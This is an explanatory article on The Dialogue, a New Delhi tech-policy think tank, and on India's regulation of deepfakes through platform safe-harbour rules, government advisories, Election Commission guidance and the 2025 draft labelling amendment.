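# The Dialogue on deepfakes and synthetic media regulation in India

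## The Dialogue and India's law on online platforms

The Dialogue is a think tank in New Delhi that works on technology law and policy, including synthetic media, which is images, audio, video or text that software has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. India has dealt with deepfakes mainly through its rules for online platforms, and The Dialogue has joined a debate that is largely about how much those platforms should be required to do.

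### The organisation

Kazim Rizvi founded The Dialogue in 2017, after working in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then leading energy policy communications at the British High Commission. In Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018), he credited the founding to "a few frustrated Indians" and said he wanted research to reach officials and the public in simple language. The Dialogue initially covered strategic affairs, sustainability and development as well as technology. Technology has since displaced the other subjects, at least in the column its staff write for a legal publisher. The column's subjects include privacy, encryption, online safety and intermediary liability, according to SCC Online's *The Dialogue*. An intermediary is a service that stores or passes on other people's content, such as a social media platform,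 and intermediary liability concerns when it is legally responsible for that content.

Much of The Dialogue's work consists of submissions to government. *Submission to TRAI’s Consultation Paper on Regulatory Framework* (2019) and *Comments on TRAI Consultation Paper* (Tripathi, Shreya and Birla, 2023), both sent to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), opposed telecom-style licences for messaging apps. They made largely the same argument, that existing law already covers these services and that a licence would burden start-ups most. The 2023 submission also relied on a report that The Dialogue had published on the same question.

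The Dialogue draws on expert meetings for its reports. Between October 2019 and February 2021 it held three consultations on encryption with Nullcon, a security conference, and used them for its *Expert Stakeholder Consultation Report on the Indian Encryption Debate* (2021). In December 2025 it held a closed-door roundtable on draft labelling rules. The public account of that meeting comes from a press release, which the news agency ANI turned into an article that ran in The Tribune, *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules*. Staff also write for the press under their own names.

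Rizvi signed the 2023 submission on The Dialogue's behalf, so it states the organisation's position. A staff member's article is weaker evidence of that position, and a guest's remark at a roundtable shows only what the guest thinks.

The Dialogue also runs the secretariat of the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), which started in July 2024. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, universities and start-ups, according to BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI*. CoRE-AI aims, among other things, to convey its members' views on AI regulation to the government. S. Krishnan, secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), sent a supportive video message to the launch, according to Business Today (2024). The Dialogue therefore has working ties both to the ministry that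 writes the platform rules and to companies that must follow them.

Membership of a coalition is not evidence of funding. The description of The Dialogue at the end of its 2019 submission lists no funders, and Rizvi named none in the 2018 interview. Both are too old to show who funds the work now.

### Safe harbour and its conditions

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 protects an intermediary, such as an online platform, from liability for what its users post. This protection, known as safe harbour, is conditional. The platform must play a largely passive part, which broadly means it does not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. It must also remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of the material or the government notifies the platform about it.

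Another condition, in Section 79(2)(c), has mattered most for deepfakes. The platform must observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes, according to the text quoted in Law and Other Things' *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour*. This clause lets the ministry add conditions for safe harbour by issuing rules, without asking Parliament to amend the Act. The current rules are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules), which replaced a set from 2011.

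A platform that loses safe harbour loses a legal defence, but losing it is not itself an offence. A victim or prosecutor must still show that some other law makes the platform liable for the video. The ministry has pointed to the Indian Penal Code's section on forgery meant to harm a reputation as one possible law. Still, a company that hosts millions of uploads a day has a strong reason to comply, because it could otherwise have to argue such cases one at a time.

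Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules names eleven kinds of content that platforms must forbid in their terms of use and take steps to keep off their services. Most deepfakes fall under two of them, misinformation or patently false information, and content that impersonates another person. In *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to the lower house of Parliament, minister of state Rajeev Chandrasekhar described deepfakes as "misinformation powered by AI". He added that they may be audio or video that someone has created or modified with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" the recipient.

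By that account, the law before 2026 regulated content by its effect on people, regardless of how it was made. The same rule applied to a crude edit and a polished AI forgery of the same speech, but these rules did not cover an AI-made advertisement that deceived nobody. The ministry restated these duties in advisories from late 2023, but the IT Rules did not yet require anyone to label AI content as such.

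Platforms with more than five million registered users in India, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries, have extra duties. Two of these, automated content screening and message tracing, drew heavy criticism, according to Analytics India Magazine. Rule 4(2) requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message in investigations involving matters such as state security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material. These grounds are narrower than those in Rule 3(1)(b), so a fake video that only damaged someone's reputation would not clearly qualify.

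The Dialogue opposed the tracing duty, and its 2021 report recommended that the government revisit it. The report argued that the duty undermines privacy, creates practical problems for industry and fails the test in the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment. Among other things, that test requires the state to use the least intrusive means available when it limits privacy.

### Reporting a fake video before 2026

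In 2024, a woman who found a video online in which software had put her face on someone else's body could complain to the platform's grievance officer, whom the IT Rules require platforms to have. The platform then had 24 hours to take the video down. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), Chandrasekhar's answer to the upper house, gives this deadline and those for other routes to removal. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown* adds that platforms had 15 days for grievances in general.

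| What reached the platform | What it had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint from the person shown, or someone acting for them, about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | Remove the content | 24 hours |
| Court order or government notice | Remove or block the content | 36 hours |
| Complaint about other content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits | Resolve the complaint | 72 hours |
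| Request from police or another agency investigating an offence | Hand over information or give assistance | 72 hours |
| Any other grievance | Resolve the complaint | 15 days |

The Supreme Court Observer describes the 24-hour limit as applying to non-consensual intimate imagery, but the ministry's wording also covers impersonation and "artificially morphed images" of the complainant. A politician whose face appeared in a fake speech could therefore complain under the 24-hour limit, even if the fake contained nothing intimate. A voter who spotted the same fake would have had to wait up to 72 hours for an answer.

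The 24-hour rule applied to content that was objectionable "prima facie", or on first sight, so the platform had to act before anyone had established that the video was fake. A complainant who disliked the grievance officer's decision, or heard nothing in time, could appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee set up by the government. Reports to the police went separately through a national cybercrime portal and a telephone helpline.

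All these deadlines started to run when somebody complained or when a court or agency intervened. A fake that spread widely in its first afternoon could do most of its damage before any of them expired.

### Shreya Singhal v. Union of India

Whether and how far a private complaint should count is a constitutional question, and the leading case is *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The Supreme Court's decision is best known for striking down Section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. The Court found the section too vague to be compatible with freedom of speech.

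The judges upheld Section 79 but narrowed it, reading "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge that comes from a court order or a notification by the government or its agency. Their reasons were practical as well as constitutional. A large platform receives millions of demands for removal, and if each one put its safe harbour at risk, the platform would have to decide which were legally sound. It would usually find it easier to delete the content. The Court did not want private companies to judge which speech was lawful under that pressure.

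The judgment also limits such orders to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution lets the state restrict speech, which include defamation, public order and decency. Falsehood alone is not a ground, so a government notice against a fake video needs some other basis. A rule that prohibits misinformation as a category fits poorly with this limit.

The deadlines for private complaints are even harder to reconcile with the ruling. Under the Court's reading of Section 79, a platform that ignores an ordinary user's complaint keeps its protection until an order arrives, but under the ministry's reading of the IT Rules, it loses that protection if it doesn't act within 24 or 72 hours. In his answer, Chandrasekhar even listed a complaint by the impersonated person, alongside court orders and government notices, as a trigger for the 36-hour duty.

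Shruti Shreya and Pranav Bhaskar Tiwari, both on The Dialogue's staff, objected to this drift in a ThePrint article, *Why diluting internet safe harbour laws threatens both child safety*. They argued that later courts had departed from *Shreya Singhal*, citing a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court told Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to block advertisements for prenatal sex tests based on their own understanding of what was illegal. They also called Section 79 a descendant of Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. But Section 230 generally protects a platform from civil claims over users' posts even after it has learned of the posts, whereas Section 79 does not.

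In *X Corp v. Union of India* (2025), the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the government's use of Section 79 to send takedown notices. It held that *Shreya Singhal*, which concerned the 2011 rules, could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. Prime Legal's *Safe Harbour Protection in India* (2026) describes the case as part of a broader move by Indian courts towards holding platforms accountable.

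Sachin Dhawan, The Dialogue's deputy director, has made the fullest case for keeping the 2015 standard. In *Accountability Not Liability*, he proposed that platforms should be liable only when they fail to act on a court or government notice. He argued that without safe harbour, platforms would monitor their users more closely and remove controversial speech as a precaution, which would hurt marginalised groups most. He conceded that official takedowns are few compared with the volume of harm. To address this, he proposed adding duties concerning platforms' systems, modelled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to publish assessments of the risks their services create and submit to independent audits.

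I find the argument about over-removal persuasive for political satire but much weaker for intimate deepfakes, because victims lose days that matter if they must first obtain an order.

The European law that Dhawan recommends is also less strict on this point than his own proposal, because a sufficiently precise notice from any user can give a platform actual knowledge of illegal content without a court or ministry.

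### Labels, watermarks, provenance data and detectors

Any duty to mark or find synthetic media relies on tools that people often run together, although they do different jobs.

A visible label is a notice that viewers can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" across a video. It tells them what the uploader or platform has declared about the content. A dishonest uploader can leave the label off or crop it out. Even an accurate label does little for the victim of an intimate deepfake, who is humiliated whether or not the content is labelled. IT for Change (2025), an Indian digital rights organisation, told the ministry that labels and user declarations do not address how fast synthetic content spreads.

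A watermark, in the technical sense, is a pattern that the generating software hides in the pixels or sound. People do not notice it, but a matching program can find it. A match is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the file. The absence of a match shows very little, because many generators add no watermark and anyone running a downloadable model can switch the watermark off. Heavy compression or editing can also damage the pattern, and a forger may be able to copy it onto a genuine recording to discredit the recording.

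Provenance data is attached to a file and records where the file came from and how it was edited. The best-known standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect later changes to the file or its record. The record is easily lost, because screenshots don't preserve it and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. A valid signature also confirms only the file's history, so footage of a staged event can carry one too.

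An automated detector is a program trained on real and synthetic examples to estimate how likely a new file is to be synthetic. It works without the cooperation of whoever made the file. Its accuracy tends to fall on compressed clips and on the output of generators that were not represented in its training data. When fakes are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 10,000 of a million videos are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos will flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

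## The 2023 advisories, the 2024 election and The Dialogue's report on deepfakes

In early November 2023, a video that seemed to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift spread on Indian social media. The original clip showed Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer, and somebody had put Mandanna's face over hers. Mandanna said she was "really hurt". On 7 November, MeitY wrote to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other platforms to remind them of their legal duties, according to Outlook Business' *Centre Sends Out Advisory To Social Media Intermediaries Over Deepfakes*.

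That letter was the first of four advisories in just over four months. In an advisory, a ministry tells platforms how it interprets their existing duties. An advisory does not have the standing of a new rule, but a platform that ignores one risks losing safe harbour, because the ministry has shown how it would argue that the platform failed in its due diligence.

### The four advisories

The November advisory added little to the law. The ministry cited the existing 36-hour limit for removals and Section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by online impersonation with up to three years in prison. It also told platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to identify deepfakes, according to the news site FairPlanet. This was more demanding, because platforms would have to look for deepfakes before anyone complained. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court had tied a platform's liability to orders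 from a court or the government.

Writing in The Indian Express about the Mandanna video, Giridhar and Singh warned against "reactionary calls for specialised regulation" and preferred to deal with deepfakes through broader rules on AI and platforms. Later in November, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that rules on deepfakes were coming. By then, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had complained about a supposed deepfake of himself dancing the garba. Waghre (2026) points out in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the video was real footage of a lookalike.

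No draft rules followed that year. Instead, the ministry sent a second advisory on 26 December but did not release the full text at the time, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). The government later described the advisory's requirements in an answer to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). Platforms had to bring their terms of use fully into line with Rule 3(1)(b), which lists prohibited content, and remind users of that list at login and at regular intervals. Such reminders may stop someone from carelessly forwarding a fake, but they are unlikely to deter the person who made it.

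The advisory of 1 March 2024 went much further. It came shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, had declared that the answer broke the IT Rules. In the advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology required anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission first and to label the model's output as possibly wrong. Platforms had to make sure that their AI tools did not show bias or threaten "the integrity of the electoral process", and had to report within 15 days on what they had done.

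One paragraph dealt directly with deepfakes. It said that if a platform's software could make or alter text, sound or images in a way that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake", the platform should attach a label or permanent metadata to the result. The ministry wanted this to help identify the software, its user and the "creator or first originator" of the fake. Almost any realistic picture could mislead somebody, so a cautious company would have had to label nearly everything its tools produced.

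Nothing in the IT Rules requires a company to get permission before it launches software, so the ministry was trying to create a new duty by letter. Ministers retreated within days. On 4 March Vaishnaw said the advisory was not binding, according to Rediff's *AI Model Testing*, though it had required compliance "with immediate effect" and mentioned prosecution. Tech Policy Press reported that Chandrasekhar said the same day that it applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups.

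The only traceable comment from someone at The Dialogue on any of the four advisories dates from this episode. Jameela Sahiba, then a senior programme manager there, objected that the ministry had not explained how a company should ask for permission or how long an answer would take. She called the advisory part of a "fragmented regulatory effort" that could hold back AI companies in India. Her remarks appear in Communications Today's *Govt’s AI advisory sparks expert discontent, urges clarity*, a reprint of a Business Standard report, alongside similar complaints from a consultancy and a trade research group. In the quoted remarks, she did not discuss deepfakes or the labelling paragraph.

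Carnegie India (2024) supports her description of the process. An official suggested to its researchers that the March advisory was another agency's idea and that MeitY itself preferred a "light touch".

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status reports but kept most of the rest, according to a comparison by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. The newspaper Udayavani reported that the labelling paragraph remained. In *From Misinformation To Fraud, The Alarming Rise Of Deepfakes In India* (Bawa, 2024), a fact-checking editor describes the label as data that could show how content was made "and by which user". The permission requirement Sahiba had complained about was therefore gone within a fortnight, but so many people had made the same complaint that The Dialogue can't claim much of the credit. A duty to identify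 users remained. The Dialogue had opposed a comparable duty for messaging services in 2021, but no statement from it on this one can be found.

### The Dialogue's report

The Dialogue's most substantial work on the subject is a report called "Deepfakes in India: Prevention, Detection, Reporting, and Compliance". The public account of it comes from SME Futures' *Deepfakes in India*, an undated magazine article. A lawyer in the article wants changes to the Indian Penal Code, which a new criminal code replaced in July 2024. If he was speaking precisely, both the article and the report are older than that.

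According to SME Futures, the report warns that deepfakes threaten people's privacy and their right to control the use of their own likeness. It also says that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse have turned up in online databases, and that fakes could undermine elections and set off more violence in places with a history of religious or ethnic violence. The article also imagines a fake of a world leader declaring war and gives figures on the size of the deepfake industry and on public concern, but it does not credit these to The Dialogue.

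This list omits financial fraud, and if the report omits it too, that is a serious gap. Bawa writes that before the 2024 election, most audio and video deepfakes aimed at Indians were attempts to scam them. Scammers used the faces or voices of people including the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar and the head of the National Stock Exchange.

The report's title names four stages, but SME Futures does not specify who should do what at each one, so the duties of developers, platforms, users and the state can be only partly reconstructed.

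The Dialogue put weight on watermarks for prevention, but argued that they would work in India only if companies applied them in a standard way across platforms and types of content. This makes sense, because a platform can't check a watermark that only another company's program can read. A common standard would also have to settle whether the watermark should identify the tool or the user. Viewers can learn that a clip is synthetic from a watermark that identifies the tool. The police could use one that identifies the user to find a suspect, but it may also expose a satirist. The March advisories leaned towards identifying the user, and SME Futures does not report which option The Dialogue preferred.

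The Dialogue's other preventive measure was education. It wanted media literacy in school curricula and public campaigns in many languages, since much of the population has little experience of judging what it sees online. That is a very large task. By July 2026 the government had held 6,650 workshops on cyber security, a subject much broader than deepfakes, for more than 1.137 million people, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026). A survey cited in Outlook Business' *Game of Shadows* put India's active internet users at 886 million in 2024, so the workshops had reached only about one person for every 780 users in that earlier total.

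The report's point most specific to India was that the available detection tools often perform poorly on the country's languages and dialects. Many were trained on English-language recordings, so they may miss a cloned voice in Bhojpuri that they would have caught in English, or treat an unfamiliar accent as a sign of forgery.

SME Futures barely covers reporting, the third stage. This is unfortunate because the choice between a private complaint and a court order is the most contested point in Indian law and the one The Dialogue's staff have argued about most. On compliance, it mentions only that The Dialogue wanted "legal frameworks" as part of a wider approach, and closer cooperation between the government, technology companies and civil society.

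The article's more specific proposals came from other people, whose views are not evidence of what The Dialogue thinks. The lawyer Siddharth Chandrashekhar called for new criminal offences, heavier penalties and mandatory consent before anyone makes synthetic media of a person. Kumar Ritesh, who runs the cyber security company Cyfirma, said that attackers were learning to evade detectors and that good training data was hard to find. Pankit Desai, who runs another security company, Sequretek, recommended machine learning for detection and continuing education for organisations. Ritesh and Desai both have a commercial interest in how seriously readers take the threat.

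### How well detection works now

SME Futures reports that detection tools from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta are 72% to 96% accurate. It does not clearly attribute these figures to The Dialogue. It also does not name the test, and without knowing which clips were used, readers can't tell whether the highest figure reflects a better detector or easier clips. The figures also predate two or more years of improvement in the software that makes fakes.

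No agreed current figure has replaced them, and the language problem persists. Shaikh (2025) wrote in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that detection tools were still not "universal or consistent across languages" in December 2025. Shaikh's example is a June 2025 clip in which the actor Shah Rukh Khan seemed to promote a "passive income" app. The fact-checking group Factly ran the clip through several detectors instead of relying on one.

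The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian collaboration between fact-checkers, academics and technology companies, has a set procedure for checking suspicious audio and video sent in by the public. If at least three tools find signs of AI manipulation, the unit passes the clip to forensic specialists and then publishes an assessment, according to its article for the World Economic Forum (2024). This is close to the cooperation that The Dialogue recommended. The weak point is the threshold, since a fake that most of the tools miss may never reach a specialist.

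Detectors can miss a manipulated clip. In 2026 the Pakistani group Soch Fact Check examined a clip in which the vlogger Mansoor Ali Khan appeared to talk about a man he had not mentioned in the original video. Hive, a commercial detector, gave a 0.4% chance that the video was AI-generated and a 16.5% chance that it contained AI-generated speech. A University at Buffalo tool rated the clip "likely authentic" with moderate confidence. The fact-checkers exposed it by finding the original. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a low detector score should not be treated as proof that a suspicious clip is authentic.

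The government has been funding Indian detection tools. MeitY told the Delhi High Court about FakeCheck, a detector that also works offline and that some police agencies were testing. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* reports that by July 2026 the government had approved 13 projects on responsible AI, including a system to detect cloned voices in real time. To close the gap that The Dialogue identified, these tools would have to work well on ordinary compressed clips in languages such as Tamil or Assamese, and the approvals don't show that they do.

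### Deepfakes in the 2024 election and after

India's general election ran in seven phases from April to June 2024. In two of the best-known fakes that circulated, the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Modi. According to Waghre, though, the fact-checking outlets Alt News and BOOM reported that synthetic media was not a significant share of the false claims they debunked. Bawa, writing in July 2024, likewise judged that the risk from AI-generated content during the election "wasn't as deep as expected".

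Parties used the technology mostly to reach voters. They translated speeches and messages into more of India's 22 official languages, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. They also recreated dead leaders. In Tamil Nadu, a cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a chief minister who died in 2016, attacked the governing party, which responded with videos of its late leader, M. Karunanidhi, praising his son. Few voters can have believed that either leader was alive, so "deceptive" seems too strong a word for these clips, although neither leader had any say in the endorsements.

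GNET also records that Meta approved 14 AI-generated election advertisements calling for violence against Muslims and an opposition leader. Campaign groups had submitted them to test Meta's screening, and the approvals are good evidence that it worked badly. The groups withdrew the advertisements before they ran, so the test doesn't show what voters saw.

Some of the most damaging material was made without AI. Someone used simple editing software to make the home minister, Amit Shah, appear to promise an end to the caste quotas known as reservations. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and several large news organisations then called the clip a deepfake, according to Bawa. A watermark scheme would not have caught it, but the existing rules on misinformation already covered it. The head of the BJP's IT cell tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic. Better detectors would help against that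 tactic only if the public trusted a finding that a recording was real.

According to SME Futures, The Dialogue warned that deepfakes could undermine elections. The 2024 record is consistent with this modest claim, but gives little support to the more alarming forecasts of that year. It also doesn't measure persuasion, because a count of fact-checks gives a fake with ten million views the same weight as one with a thousand.

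In its report at the end of 2024, Alt News noted an increase in synthetic media after the general election but gave no numbers, according to Waghre. The tools for making synthetic media improved rapidly during 2025.

State elections gave stronger grounds for concern. Late on the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked recordings that implicated a member of a rival party, among others, in a scam. BOOM and another fact-checking group, Logically Facts, concluded that at least three of the clips were probably AI-generated, but voters had only hours to find that out. During 2025, official BJP accounts repeatedly posted material demonising Muslims, seldom with the labels that the Election Commission had asked for. Opposition parties used synthetic media against Modi, and parties again used generative AI for outreach in Bihar's election.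 Waghre infers that parties made few fakes in 2024 because of technological limits rather than restraint. The later record fits that reading, as does the fact that no party pledged to renounce deceptive synthetic media when 15 organisations asked them to in an open letter in February 2024.

### The Election Commission's advisories

The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, has issued its own advisories to political parties. It issued the first after the Delhi High Court asked it to consider petitioners' concerns about deepfakes. Waghre describes what each advisory required.

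| Advisory | What the Commission asked of parties |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Keep synthetic videos that break existing law or the election code of conduct off party accounts; remove them within three hours of notice; identify and warn those responsible |
| January 2025 | Label synthetic media in campaign material |
| October 2025 | Make the label cover at least 10% of the visible area; name the creator in the caption or metadata; use nobody's likeness or voice without consent; keep records for the Commission to inspect |

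The three-hour limit was far shorter than any deadline platforms then faced, but the Commission did not say who had to give notice or how. The 10% label closely followed a draft that MeitY had published two days earlier. The October advisory's consent rule protects a person depicted in a fake more than a label can, because it prohibits using a rival's cloned voice without consent even if the content is labelled "AI-generated".

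Enforcement has been the main weakness. The Maharashtra recordings were still on the BJP's account in January 2026, and there was no public evidence that the Commission had acted on them. Neither of its later advisories mentioned the incident directly. Waghre, a former head of the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, links this silence to wider allegations that the Commission favours the BJP. Even if the allegation is wrong, an advisory gives a party little reason to delete a useful fake if there is no penalty for keeping it.

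Individuals have had less freedom to share synthetic videos of politicians. In January 2024 police arrested a young man in Tamil Nadu for sharing a satirical AI video of a former chief minister, according to FairPlanet. That May, the Kolkata police threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of West Bengal's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, dancing. Modi praised the "creativity" of a similar video of himself.

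## The 2025 labelling draft and The Dialogue's roundtable

In March 2024, MeitY sent platforms a letter telling them to label possible deepfakes. On 22 October 2025, it proposed a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would make labelling a condition of safe harbour, with public comments due by 6 November. The Dialogue held its closed-door roundtable on 8 December, a month after that deadline. It has no traceable submission or article of its own on the draft, so its recorded contribution is an account of its guests' views.

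### What the draft required

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) introduced the term "synthetically generated information" (SGI) for anything "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not require the content to mislead anyone. A genuine interview with the background noise removed fits it, because software altered the recording and it appears true.

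Rule 3(3) applied to companies whose tools make or alter such content. They had to attach a prominent label or a "permanent unique metadata or identifier", and either one had to be visible or audible. That requirement is muddled, since viewers can't normally see metadata. The label or identifier had to cover at least 10% of an image or video, or play during the first 10% of an audio clip. The company could not let users remove it.

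On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, a label covering ten per cent of the screen would be a strip 192 pixels high across the full width. In a 60-second audio clip, the notice would take up the first six seconds, and the law firm Nishith Desai Associates pointed out that a ten-minute clip would open with a minute-long notice.

Rule 4(1A) applied only to the largest platforms, the significant social media intermediaries. Before publishing anything, they had to ask the uploader whether it was SGI, use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to check the answer, and label anything found to be synthetic. This second label only had to be clear and prominent, and the 10% minimum did not apply to it. A platform that knowingly permitted, or "failed to act upon", SGI that broke the rules would count as having failed in its due diligence and could lose safe harbour. The draft set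 no penalty for users who lied in the declaration.

### The ministry's reasons

In its explanatory note, the ministry cited the use of deepfakes to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit fraud. Outlook Money quoted Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, giving a simpler reason: "It is important that users know what they are seeing". S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, said in Rediff's *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025) that people could post whatever they liked as long as they labelled it, and that enforcement would apply only to unlawful content.

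Krishnan's last assurance is hard to reconcile with the draft, which made no such distinction when it defined how a platform fails in its due diligence. He had a point in practice, because people would have little reason to sue over a harmless unlabelled video. But a platform can't know at upload which videos a court will later find defamatory, so it would have to treat every unlabelled one as a risk.

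A blanket rule is attractive in one respect, because platforms would have to determine how someone made a video, which is at least a factual matter, but not whether the video is harmful. The Supreme Court had warned in *Shreya Singhal* against leaving private companies to judge which speech is lawful. Outside the government, The Free Press Journal's *India’s Proposal To Mandate AI-Generated Content Labelling Marks A Crucial Step* (2025) also supported the proposal, calling it timely and necessary.

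### Who spoke at the roundtable

The organisers' press release, which The Tribune carried, describes the participants as creators, legal experts, brand representatives and digital platforms, and names three of them.

Tuheena Raj, a content creator, distinguished "AI-authored" content from "AI-enhanced" content and said that almost everything in the industry was now enhanced. Raj worried about losing viewers' trust if every video carried an AI banner "just because I used captions or a clean-up tool", and thought strong labels belonged mainly on deepfakes and on content about finance, health and politics.

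Shivani Singh of Glance, part of the InMobi Group, said that even "mature" jurisdictions did not yet have such detailed rules on tagging synthetic media. She doubted that blanket labelling would solve the deepfake problem. Akshat Agarwal of AASA Chambers objected that the draft did not grade content by risk, and said labelling could become "a blunt instrument that penalises innovation without meaningfully curbing harm". Unnamed people from advertising, which already uses AI for scriptwriting, editing and translation, warned of "liability dumping", meaning that the burden of compliance would end up with small creators and agencies.

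The participants asked for clearer definitions and for exemptions covering routine edits and accessibility tools. They preferred shared standards for provenance data over heavy detection duties. They also wanted risk-tiered regulation, in which duties increase with the harm a type of content can do.

The organisers quoted no deepfake victims, fact-checkers or government officials, though some may have attended. Everyone quoted came from, or spoke about, businesses that would have to apply the labels or be affected by them. This gap matters because a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video needs the video taken down, and neither the draft's labels nor the participants' remedies would get it removed.

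Nobody from The Dialogue is quoted either. The organisers chose to publish only critical remarks, so they presumably wanted the ministry to hear them, but this is only weak evidence that The Dialogue agrees with any particular remark. One remedy does match The Dialogue's earlier report on deepfakes, which also called for companies to adopt a common standard, in that case for watermarks.

Opinion in the creative industries is more varied than the press release suggests. In November 2026, after the actors Janhvi Kapoor and Keerthy Suresh complained about misuse of AI, the visual effects expert CB Arun Kumar called for the law to require bold AI labels on social media, according to Hindustan Times' *VFX expert Arun Kumar calls for law to mandate bold labelling* (2026).

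### Criticism from outside the industry

Three groups with less obvious commercial interests criticised the draft on similar grounds. WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that works with video, wanted the ministry to drop the 10% label and the automated checks, and eventually to replace the whole approach with a dedicated AI law. In its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, the digital rights group SFLC.in questioned whether the ministry had the power to make these rules and complained that they did not target particular harms. It thought the Election Commission's October advisory, with its consent rule and three-hour deadline for removals, was a stronger model.

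The Indian Governance and Policy Project (IGAP), a think tank, was the mildest of the three. According to Fazal (2025), in *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*, IGAP called the sharing of responsibility between users and platforms a constructive step but wanted risk tiers and technical standards that companies could meet.

### Captions and face swaps

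Raj was right about captions. IGAP thought the definition could also cover colour correction, autocorrect, translation and background blur, and Nishith Desai Associates thought it could extend to text merely corrected with an AI tool. The Takshashila Institution, another think tank, added that people will disagree about what "reasonably appears" true.

But the line between authored and enhanced content is a poor replacement. The Rashmika Mandanna video was an enhanced version of genuine footage, and so is a real speech in which a fraudster has changed one sentence. An entirely AI-generated landscape, meanwhile, may deceive nobody. WITNESS proposed a better test, under which software must have materially shaped the content's form or meaning, and the result must be intended or reasonably likely to mislead people about its origin or authenticity. This test covers face swaps but not captions.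 It is less simple than a blanket rule because somebody has to judge how likely a video is to mislead, but the loss is fairly small, since the draft's own test of what appears true also needed a judgement.

The harm to creators' credibility is less certain. IT for Change told the ministry that research had found labels to have limited effect on how persuasive or accurate people find content. If so, a banner may hurt an honest creator less than Raj feared, although viewers could still think less of the creator without doubting anything in the video. If nearly every video carried a banner, Raj's would not stand out, but the banners would also no longer be useful to viewers.

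### Who would carry the liability

The draft imposed duties on toolmakers and platforms, and required only an honest declaration from a small advertising agency. "Liability dumping" would therefore have to happen by contract. A brand could, for instance, make its agency guarantee that every advertisement was correctly labelled and pay if one was not. That is plausible, but the press release gives no example.

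None of the quoted participants asked whether a company like OpenAI is an intermediary, which is a larger question about liability. SFLC.in argued that ChatGPT generates content itself and does not just handle other people's, so Rule 3(3) could not apply to it unless Parliament amended the IT Act. IT for Change feared that if the rule did apply, such companies might claim safe harbour for their own models' output merely by attaching a label. Developers would be treated leniently either way, which seems a more serious defect than the one the advertisers described.

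### Grading by risk

Nishith Desai Associates outlined a possible tiered system, with visible or audible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable metadata for the rest. Law School Policy Review (2025) likewise favoured thresholds tied to harm.

Sorting content by risk is difficult. Someone promoting a fake investment scheme will not declare the video high-risk, and a detector can't determine a video's purpose. Platforms can identify a topic more easily than an intention, so Raj's list of finance, health and politics might work as a first filter, though it would put political satire in the strictest tier unless the rules exempted it. Intimate deepfakes would need a separate rule on removal. Risk tiers are still an improvement on the draft, but they need to be worked out in more detail than in the press release.

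### Practice abroad

Singh's comparison was partly right. IGAP knew of no precedent for the 10% rule. The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum label size and makes allowances for art and satire, according to WITNESS. California's AB 853 requires AI developers, large platforms and device makers to support provenance data but does not mandate visible labels.

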